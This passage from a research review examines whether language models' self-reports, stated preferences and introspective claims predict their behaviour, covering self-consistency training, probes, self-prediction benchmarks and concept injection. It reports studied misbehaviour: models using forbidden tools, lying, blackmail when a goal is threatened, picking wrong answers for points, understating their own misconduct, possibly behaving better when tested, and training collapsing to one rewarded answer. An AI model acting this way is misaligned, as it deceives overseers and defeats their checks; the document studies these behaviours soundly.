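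Monperrus recommends a similar comparison for specifications, in which two engineers or two independent language models implement the same specification. Differences in how the programs behave would expose ambiguities. But if the specification clearly describes the wrong behavior, both programs will behave that way, so the comparison can show that a specification is ambiguous but not that it is wrong.

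### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Researchers have also trained language models to agree with themselves in their answers to tasks, mostly mathematics problems, rather than in their self-descriptions. The researchers can check these answers afterwards against known solutions, which most self-descriptions don't have.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each problem 64 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that matched it. The model trained on the test problems but never saw the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME problems and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, an easier set. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. In mathematics, single answers from the trained model were more accurate than majority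 votes from the original.

This is surprising because the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the AIME problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when a wrong answer won the vote, most wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward.

That figure makes the reward look better than it is. Suppose that 17 of 100 answers agree on a wrong number, 10 are right, and the other 73 are scattered among other wrong numbers. The 73 correctly earn nothing, so 73% of the rewards are correct. But only the 17 that agree on the wrong number earn anything, so training on this problem alone would teach the model the wrong answer.

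*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that on a single problem, this kind of training drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. For example, suppose a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 35%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the more common answer, then after four rounds the wrong answer has risen to 91% and the right one has fallen to 5%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and proposes breaking it by checking answers with an outside tool.

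### Why wrong votes can still help

Models train on many problems at once, and the errors on different problems can cancel out. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that at practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems.

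The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether they push the weights in a common direction. Suppose that 77 of 256 problems have wrong labels and each error pushes by one unit. If the directions are unrelated, the errors add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √77, or 9 units. If the directions are all the same, they add up to 77 units. The useful part of the training signal shares a direction across problems, so as the batch gets larger it grows faster than unrelated errors, but not faster than errors that share a direction of their own.

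Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping some correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones. They then compared the direction of the resulting training step with the direction under correct rewards, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

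| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by response length |
|---|---|---|
| about 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| about 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| about 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With majority voting, 7.5% of the rewards were wrong and the value was 0.997, so the errors behaved like random ones. This also explains how training on majority votes can lead a model to correct answers on problems where the vote was wrong. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training on different problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66.

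Training with correct rewards still helped more. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for a short time, so their explanation is best supported for the early stages of training.

### How the training collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer with the same kind of reward. On two sets of problems, its accuracy rose about as much as when the reward was based on correct answers. On a harder third set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached with correct answers, then collapsed. Agreement rose sharply at the same time, because the model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to every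 problem.

The reward explains this behaviour, because a model that gives one answer to every problem always agrees with itself and so gets the highest possible reward. Learning to do this can be easier than learning more mathematics. Giving the same answer every time is also the most widely shared error possible, since it affects every problem in the batch. Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they used a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Agreement alone would not have revealed the collapse, because it was highest when the training failed.

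Other rewards that come from the model itself have the same weakness. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several, including rewards for agreement and for confidence, in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* With all of them, performance rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the original model than on the details of the method. They conclude that such training strengthens the model's initial preferences, which helps when the model's confidence correlates with correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. Training on small sets of problems, however, avoided collapse even when all the initial preferences were wrong.

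The original model's preferences depend largely on its pretraining. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics, improved on mathematics and science under rewards of this kind. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining text. In both cases, the models quickly reached high rewards without getting much better at new problems. Further pretraining on mathematics and examples of explicit reasoning enabled a Llama model to improve where it had failed before.

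*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a formal framework for when a model's own labels are reliable. Wilson and colleagues' criterion is a start, and it suggests that rewarding agreement would be a poor way to correct a self-model, because errors about one's own abilities are often in the same direction. For example, every model that Barkan and colleagues tested on short programming tasks overestimated its success rate, and a majority vote would not correct an error that all the estimates share. Collapse to a single answer would also be hard to notice. An agent that always put its chance of success at 80% would earn full reward, and this would look much more reasonable than giving the same answer to every mathematics problem.

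### Searching a model for consistent beliefs

Consistency can also serve as a clue to what a model already knows. Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The researchers pair a question such as "Are cats mammals?" with the answer "Yes" and then with "No", and record the model's internal activity each time. They train a probe to turn these two records into probabilities of truth, p⁺ and p⁻. The probe never sees the correct answers. It learns by minimising the average of

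[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because without it the probe could assign 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy both requirements.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the question can satisfy both the consistency and confidence terms. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Both terms are then exactly zero for every question. A probe that gets every answer wrong can also score perfectly, so researchers use some known answers to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true".

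The proof doesn't establish which feature a probe will learn, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave film reviews to a model called Chinchilla, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes that had previously identified whether a review was positive now did no better than chance, and many perfectly identified the final word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. Simpler methods that ignored consistency gave similar results, so the consistency requirement seems to have contributed little even when the probes succeeded.

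Wen and colleagues got much better results by adding a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives true-or-false labels to a whole set of statements and looks for the labelling with the highest score

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled statements) − I.

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label yᵢ on statement xᵢ given the other labelled statements, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the most likely label given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, which helps it escape poor starting points.

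The researchers then fine-tuned models on the labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. On the blog posts, where the consistent human annotators had scored 60%, both kinds of training reached about 80%.

The contradiction count mainly prevented useless solutions. Without it, when the task was to judge which of two responses was more helpful, the search nearly always gave every statement the same label. On TruthfulQA this seldom happened, and removing the count did little harm. Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to the other requirement, that the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. Accuracy therefore came from what the model had learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence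 Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, proving that such methods succeed when the model's initial predictions closely approximate the process that generates the data.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

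*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods under less favorable conditions. In one experiment, each political statement was true or false and also leaned left or right. When the researchers asked about truth, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, and when some statements had no definite answer. Combining several methods helped only partly.

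Searching an agent's claims about itself this way would face both the poem problem and the politics problem. Pretraining text describes what AI assistants are supposed to be like, but it doesn't cover a new agent's success rate, just as it doesn't cover one person's private taste for poems about the sun. "I am careful", "I admit my mistakes" and "I know my limits" predict one another well and don't contradict each other, so the search could label all three true even if all three were false.

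## How accurate are self-reports that are consistent?

Language models describe their own behaviour very consistently, but their descriptions are often wrong and tend to fit other models about as well. For example, Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would use a forbidden tool under pressure, and every model said that it never would. This was true of GPT-5.5, which never used the tool in the final test, but the models that did use it understated their rate of use by 42 percentage points on average.

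### Predicting nine kinds of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar's main study, from September 2026, covers nine behavioural benchmarks and twelve model entries. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each tested with and without reasoning.

Each benchmark has several conditions, such as exam subjects or types of customer request. The researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way in each condition, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated the predictions with the measurements. A model can therefore score well even if all its predictions are too low. The researchers chose their prompts using one part of the data and wrote down their main claims before scoring the rest. They left out cases where a model's behaviour was too constant or too noisy to predict.

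The table gives the average correlations. For the first column of figures, models saw only a description of the situation. For the other three, they saw the exact test items.

| Behaviour | Description only, about itself | Test items, about itself | Test items, about AI agents in general | Test items, other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
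| Using a forbidden tool | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Caving in to a user | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Handing the customer over to a human | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
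| Blackmail and similar acts when a goal is threatened | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Random variation in the models' answers does not explain these low scores. The researchers split each model's repeated predictions into two halves and found that the halves correlated at 0.8 to 0.95. Even at 0.8, this variation would only multiply a correlation by √0.8, or about 0.89, so removing it would raise the average correlation from 0.04 to about 0.045.

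Scores were low partly because models often gave the same figure for every condition, usually zero, and a constant prediction scores zero. When the researchers instead described two situations and asked the models in which one they were more likely to act in the given way, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.22, and from 0 to 0.21 for forbidden tools. The models evidently had some relevant information that they didn't express as a rate, but it may not have been about themselves.

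### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

When models saw the test items, the generic-subject control scored 0.28 and the question about the model itself scored 0.24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other models' answers about themselves scored higher, at 0.35, but the comparison is unfair because that figure averages several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors.

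Comparing one model with another removes that advantage. On average, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's. During development, models' answers about forbidden tool use and exam accuracy had seemed to predict their own behaviour better than another model's, with advantages of 0.21 and 0.17. In the final test, the advantages were −0.11 and 0.03.

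A model can show self-knowledge in this kind of comparison only if it behaves differently from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the predictable variation as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models tend to find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge could add almost nothing there. For breaking the airline's policy, it was about 0.97.

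The question about the model itself did beat the generic one on both airline benchmarks, by about 0.20. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Models differ a lot on these behaviours, which supports that reading, but other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better, and each benchmark had only seven conditions in the final test.

The researchers also gave models a record of their measured rates in some conditions and asked them to predict their rates in the rest. The correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' rates with a correlation of 0.28. Claude might be better at reading records, so the researchers had six models each make predictions from their own record and from those of the other five. The models predicted their own behaviour no better than the others' (0.24 against 0.25).

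The generic-subject control may be flawed. If the description of the situation says "you" throughout, a model might imagine its own response even when the final question is about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person. Six models that saw the test items then scored 0.37 when asked about themselves and 0.38 when asked about a generic agent.

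The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated with it at 0.53. After the researchers accounted for this average, a model's self-predictions from the test items still correlated with its behaviour at 0.12. Some of this remaining correlation could be due to self-knowledge, but a model could also have noticed something about the items that would help it predict any model's behaviour.

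### Flattering answers

On the six benchmarks where a high rate is harmful, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when the models could see the test items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were 7 points higher. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the final results, so they treat it as descriptive.

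A flattering answer can also be the more accurate one. When models saw only a description of the test in which a wrong answer scores highly, they predicted that AI agents would choose that answer at a rate 31 points above the models' own measured rate. Their predictions of their own rate were only 2 points too low. Without this benchmark, the 15-point difference would be about 11 points on the other five.

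Across all nine benchmarks, answers to the generic question had much less signed bias than answers to the question about the model itself (−0.07 versus −0.19), but their average absolute error was slightly larger (0.27 versus 0.25).

Models may interpret "How often would you do this?" as a question about what they should do. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, six models answered exactly zero 72% of the time about themselves and 49% of the time about AI agents. "I would not" is sensible as a statement of policy, but it predicts a model's behavior poorly if the model sometimes does it anyway.

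Models might also know their true rates but not admit them. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They gave a model a list of behaviours, sometimes including a sensitive one, and asked only how many it would engage in. The average increase in the count when the list includes the sensitive behaviour gives the rate of that behaviour without a direct admission. These predicted rates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour, so this method uncovered no hidden self-knowledge.

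In some conditions, Llama 4 Maverick did report using forbidden tools when it was asked in slang and told that models do this all the time. Its answers then correlated with its behaviour at about 0.47. The same prompt didn't work on the other models.

More explicit questions made the denials stronger. Given a brief description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite said it would choose the high-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time. When the researchers explained that they were measuring how often it picked a wrong answer for points, its figure dropped to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's dropped from 44% to 8%.

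Another possibility is that the models' self-reports were accurate about situations unlike those in the benchmarks. Blandfort and Pawar had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, then measured behaviour in those too. If the self-reports described behaviour in such scenarios, they should have fitted the new scenarios better than the benchmarks. They did for demographic bias (0.53 in the new scenarios, 0.35 in the benchmark), but not for choosing wrong answers for points (−0.02 and 0.18) or breaking the airline's policy (−0.14 and 0.47).

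### Do frontier models know themselves better?

Blandfort and Pawar compared frontier and smaller models on four benchmarks: demographic bias, exam accuracy, caving in to a user, and choosing wrong answers for points. The frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so the study neither shows nor rules out an improvement with scale. Across all twelve entries, higher exam scores tended to go with better self-reports (a correlation of 0.48), but this could be due to chance, especially as three of the models appear twice.

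Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models predict their own behaviour from the test items. It also improved their answers to the generic question, so it probably made them better at predicting AI systems in general.

The best-behaved models are hard to assess with this method. GPT-5.5 claimed it would never use a forbidden tool, and in the final test it never did. But correlations can't be calculated for a rate that is always zero, so the study had to leave out both GPT-5.5 entries on this benchmark, along with seven similar cases. We can therefore learn little from its averages about models that truthfully deny misbehaving. Even a true denial would be poor evidence of self-knowledge, because models that did use the tool gave the same answer.

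The zeros may be misleading if a model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. An answer of "never" would then be true in the test but could be false in ordinary use, and none of the study's controls can detect this. The researchers also note that they tried only light reasoning, and that in the benchmarks with agents, models saw only the start of an interaction and had to predict the rest.

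### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Some stated preferences predict behaviour well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models on their preferences among 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model chose between every pair of entities five times and ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

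The researchers never told the models to act on their preferences. But when a simulated user asked, in separate conversations, which of two entities to donate to, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less.

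These results are far better than a correlation of 0.04, but the task was easier because the models didn't have to forecast their own behaviour. They chose between two entities when asked for a preference, then made much the same choice when asked for advice. Slama and colleagues also acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

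The study doesn't establish that a model's preferences predict its own advice better than they predict another model's. Blandfort and Pawar criticise earlier research on stated preferences for lacking this comparison. It matters because models often have similar preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, measured preferences over outcomes such as saving human or animal lives and found them generally similar across models. If all five of Slama's models preferred the same charities, any one model's ranking would predict the other four models' advice.

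Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One was less accurate for entities it preferred, and two showed no significant effect.

On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect of preferences. They compared only each model's five favourite and five least favourite entities, with five runs per task, so they could have missed a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. The two findings are compatible, since an agent can persist longer without succeeding more often.

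Highly consistent preferences can still fail to influence behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to the choices of each of seven models. The rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

Models may also state nobler preferences than they act on. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-off questions with those inferred from strategic games. The models' answers to the questions implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their choices in the games did.

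The size of such gaps depends partly on how researchers ask about preferences. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing studies for relying heavily on forced choices between two options. A model that is almost indifferent between honesty and kindness has to pick one, and may look inconsistent when a small change in context leads it to pick the other.

### Personality questionnaires

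Personality questionnaires provide another test of whether stable self-reports predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-control. The training that turns a language model into an assistant made its scores significantly more stable on every trait except agreeableness. It also made the correlations between scores more like those found in people. For example, assistants that scored higher on neuroticism scored lower on self-control.

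The researchers then gave 12 trained models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its agreeableness score but barely affected how often it gave in to a user.

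This is good evidence against interpreting a model's questionnaire answers as one would a person's, but weaker evidence that the answers contain no information about its behaviour. A trait might predict different behaviour in a model than in a person. Stable scores are also hard to correlate with anything. Han and colleagues looked for links between traits and behaviour within each model as they varied the prompt and the randomness of its output. A model that always rated its agreeableness 4.8 out of 5 would show no link to sycophancy, even if that rating were accurate.

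Answers to questions about a specific behaviour predict that behaviour better than answers about broad traits do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards the task they were about to do. For example, they might ask whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to results in people. The most predictive Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on these tasks.

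The averages combine very different results from individual models, though. Across all four tasks, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In a single conversation, a model can read its earlier answers and act on them, so its self-report may influence the behaviour it seems to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. The link between the two remained for honesty and implicit bias but broke down for sycophancy. Sycophantic behaviour was also inconsistent across conversations, so a model had no stable tendency to report.

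For implicit bias, the surviving link between self-report and behaviour was negative, with a correlation of −0.59 in the single-conversation test. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it then tended to give more stereotyped answers. A researcher who knows this can use the self-report to predict behaviour, but a user who takes it at face value will be misled.

Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models personas. This made the models' self-reports more consistent across conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

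### Consistency tests of explanations

A model's explanation of its answer is also a self-report. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and its explanation is that the word "dull" was decisive. A researcher can delete "dull" and have the model classify the edited review in a separate conversation. If the model still classifies it as negative, the explanation seems to be wrong.

Madsen and colleagues applied checks of this kind in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024). Whether the explanations passed depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure the self-consistency of a model's outputs rather than faithfulness, which is agreement between an explanation and the computation that produced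 the answer.

In the film review example, the model's explanation could pass the test even if it were false. The model might have judged the overall tone without giving "dull" any special role, and deleting the word could still improve the tone just enough to change the judgment. A true explanation could also fail, because once "dull" is gone, the model might reach the same judgment by relying on "tedious" in the next sentence.

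Deleting a word and getting a new judgment from the model directly tests the accuracy of "I would have answered differently without that word", because that is a claim about behaviour. The new judgment is only indirect evidence for "That word caused my answer", which is a claim about what happened inside the model.

### Do models notice contradictions in their own seed?

Models often notice contradictions in a description of an AI, but some overlook them when the description is their own. In an experiment in *The Artificial Self*, 15 models each received an identity in the system prompt and rated how they would feel about switching to others. One of the seven identities equated the model with its weights. Another was a contradictory version of the same text, which described each running copy of the model, for instance, as both fully the model and a completely separate entity.

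On a scale from −2 to 2, the models rated the original version 0.59 on average and the contradictory one −1.72. Five models gave the contradictory version −2 every time. A paraphrase of the original scored 0.58, so the models were responding to meaning more than wording.

The contradictions in this experiment were easy to spot because only one identity was contradictory and the models saw it next to the coherent original. A 2026 follow-up, published as a forum post, used contradictory versions of six identities and never showed a model both versions of the same identity. Five models rated identities in 12 sets, for a total of 4,200 trials.

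Every coherent identity still received a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart. But when the five models' own prompts contained a contradictory identity, their average rating of that identity was the highest in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

This was mostly because of GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which in every set-up preferred the identity they had been given. GPT-4o rarely mentioned contradictions at all. Grok was good at finding them in other identities but almost never found them in its own. In one trial, it criticised two contradictory identities, then gave its own contradictory identity 5 out of 5 and described it as having no contradictions.

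Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its prompt and often rated the identity poorly. Sometimes it kept the identity anyway, after deciding that someone had planted the contradictory sentences as a test and that it could ignore them. At other times, it argued that the contradictions reflected real uncertainty about what it was.

The follow-up has no error bars or significance tests, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Its new contradictions may also have been milder than the original ones, which would make them easier to accept.

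Models also tend to favor the coherent identity they are given. In another experiment from *The Artificial Self*, 13 models received one of six such identities, which equated the model with, for example, a single conversation, its weights or its character. Whichever identity they received, they rated it between 4.49 and 4.96 out of 5 on average, and it was their top choice in 75% to 96% of trials. A model's approval of its identity is therefore poor evidence that the identity describes it well, since it would probably have approved of a different one.

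Approval also doesn't establish that the identity affects what the agent does. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) distinguishes between talking like a stable self and being organised like one. An agent can make all the right statements about itself even if the constraints behind them are not jointly active when it chooses an action. For example, its prompt might say that it always asks before deleting files and never interrupts the user. The agent could endorse both statements whenever asked, but it can't follow both when it needs to delete a file.

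## What can test a self-report when consistency cannot?

A self-report is easiest to check when a researcher already knows the right answer. With a robot arm, the researcher can measure the arm with a ruler. With a language model, the researcher can put a known state into the network, or read a quantity such as a probability from it, and compare the model's report with that state or quantity.

### Putting a known concept into the network

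In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used concept injection to test Claude models. To get the pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. In some trials he added a pattern to the activity at one layer while the model answered, and in others he added nothing.

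Lindsey counts a description of an internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria.

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers internally that it is in the state, instead of just turning the state into words.

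| Report | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|
| "I read my poem aloud before sending it" | Accuracy |
| "I am a transformer", learned by heart in training | Grounding |
| "My output is very random", inferred from the text so far | Internality |
| "I am thinking about love", after someone boosts the word "love" | Metacognitive representation |

To test the last criterion, Lindsey asked whether the model detected anything. A bread pattern makes the model more likely to say "bread", but has no obvious link to the word "yes". He acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

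At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, counting only those where the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely. Injecting the patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

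In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting an injected concept and then added that the ocean remained calm. In another, it noticed the concept "amphitheaters" only after writing the word, which fails the internality criterion. When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

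Researchers can also use concept injection to produce a false self-report deliberately. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model evidently used its earlier activity to judge whether it had meant to say something, so altering that activity could fool it.

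### Detecting a concept without knowing which one

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so true false-alarm rates of several per cent remain possible.

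Several results suggest that detecting a concept and naming it are separate processes.

- Wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common one, at 21.3%.
- When the researchers put the concept word into the model's earlier reply, naming improved more than detection did at every layer. At one layer, Qwen's naming rate rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer.
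- When they stopped the injection just before Qwen answered, it detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less at later layers.
- Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its answer. Correct names came later, after about 43 words on average at one layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The continuing injection then pushes some of them towards the right word. If so, a model that reports "I detect an injected thought about bread" has a real basis for saying it detected something, but its naming of bread is partly luck.

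Even the detection rates may be inflated. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into Qwen and asked it whether a different model, shown in a transcript, had received one. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, yet injections at many layers produced a yes about as often as when the question was about Qwen itself. Its claims of detection at those layers may reflect only a tendency to answer yes to this kind of question.

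At other layers, Qwen answered yes more often about itself, but it still made some strange claims. With a strong injection at layer 30, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of answers, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate in the same conditions, so a bias towards yes doesn't seem to fully explain the detections.

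An earlier version of the paper treated the difference between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about the other model as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own states. The authors have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about the other model was much longer, and when they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at early layers also fell. Some of the difference remained when they used a shorter question about another entity, but the result depended heavily on wording. The generic-subject control needs the same care, since changing the subject of a question can easily change other things about it.

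### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. It describes the process in terms of features, which are recurring patterns of activity that a separate tool picks out. Features that the researchers call gates promote the model's default answer, "No", and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Earlier in the network, hundreds of thousands of features called evidence carriers each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and weakly suppress the gates. If they suppress the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

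The researchers tested this account by changing the gates' activity. When they reset the gates to their usual activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into trials without one, Gemma claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming, reducing Gemma's success rate from 57.7% to 46.2% when the researchers began its answer with "Yes" and made it name a concept.

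This kind of detector isn't present from the start. Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3%) as in trials with one. In another model, OLMo, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while training only to imitate the preferred answers didn't produce it. None of this training was about injected concepts.

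Assistant training can also hide what a model detects. Removing the activity pattern associated with refusals raised the rate at which Gemma detected injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, but with false alarms in 7.3% of control trials. Adding a single trained pattern raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts, so "I don't detect anything" is weak evidence that the network contains no sign of an injection.

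Researchers can train a model to be good at detecting and naming concepts injected into its activations, because they know the right answer in every trial. *Steering Awareness* (2025) did this with light fine-tuning. Its best results on new concepts were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming, with no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

The naming results remain open to dispute. *Latent Introspection* (2026) had a model pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Its choices carried 0.52 to 1.66 bits of information about the correct concept. Perfect choices among nine equally likely concepts would carry log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising where it came from. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges that it hasn't established whether detecting and naming share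 a mechanism.

### Comparing judgements with the model's own probabilities

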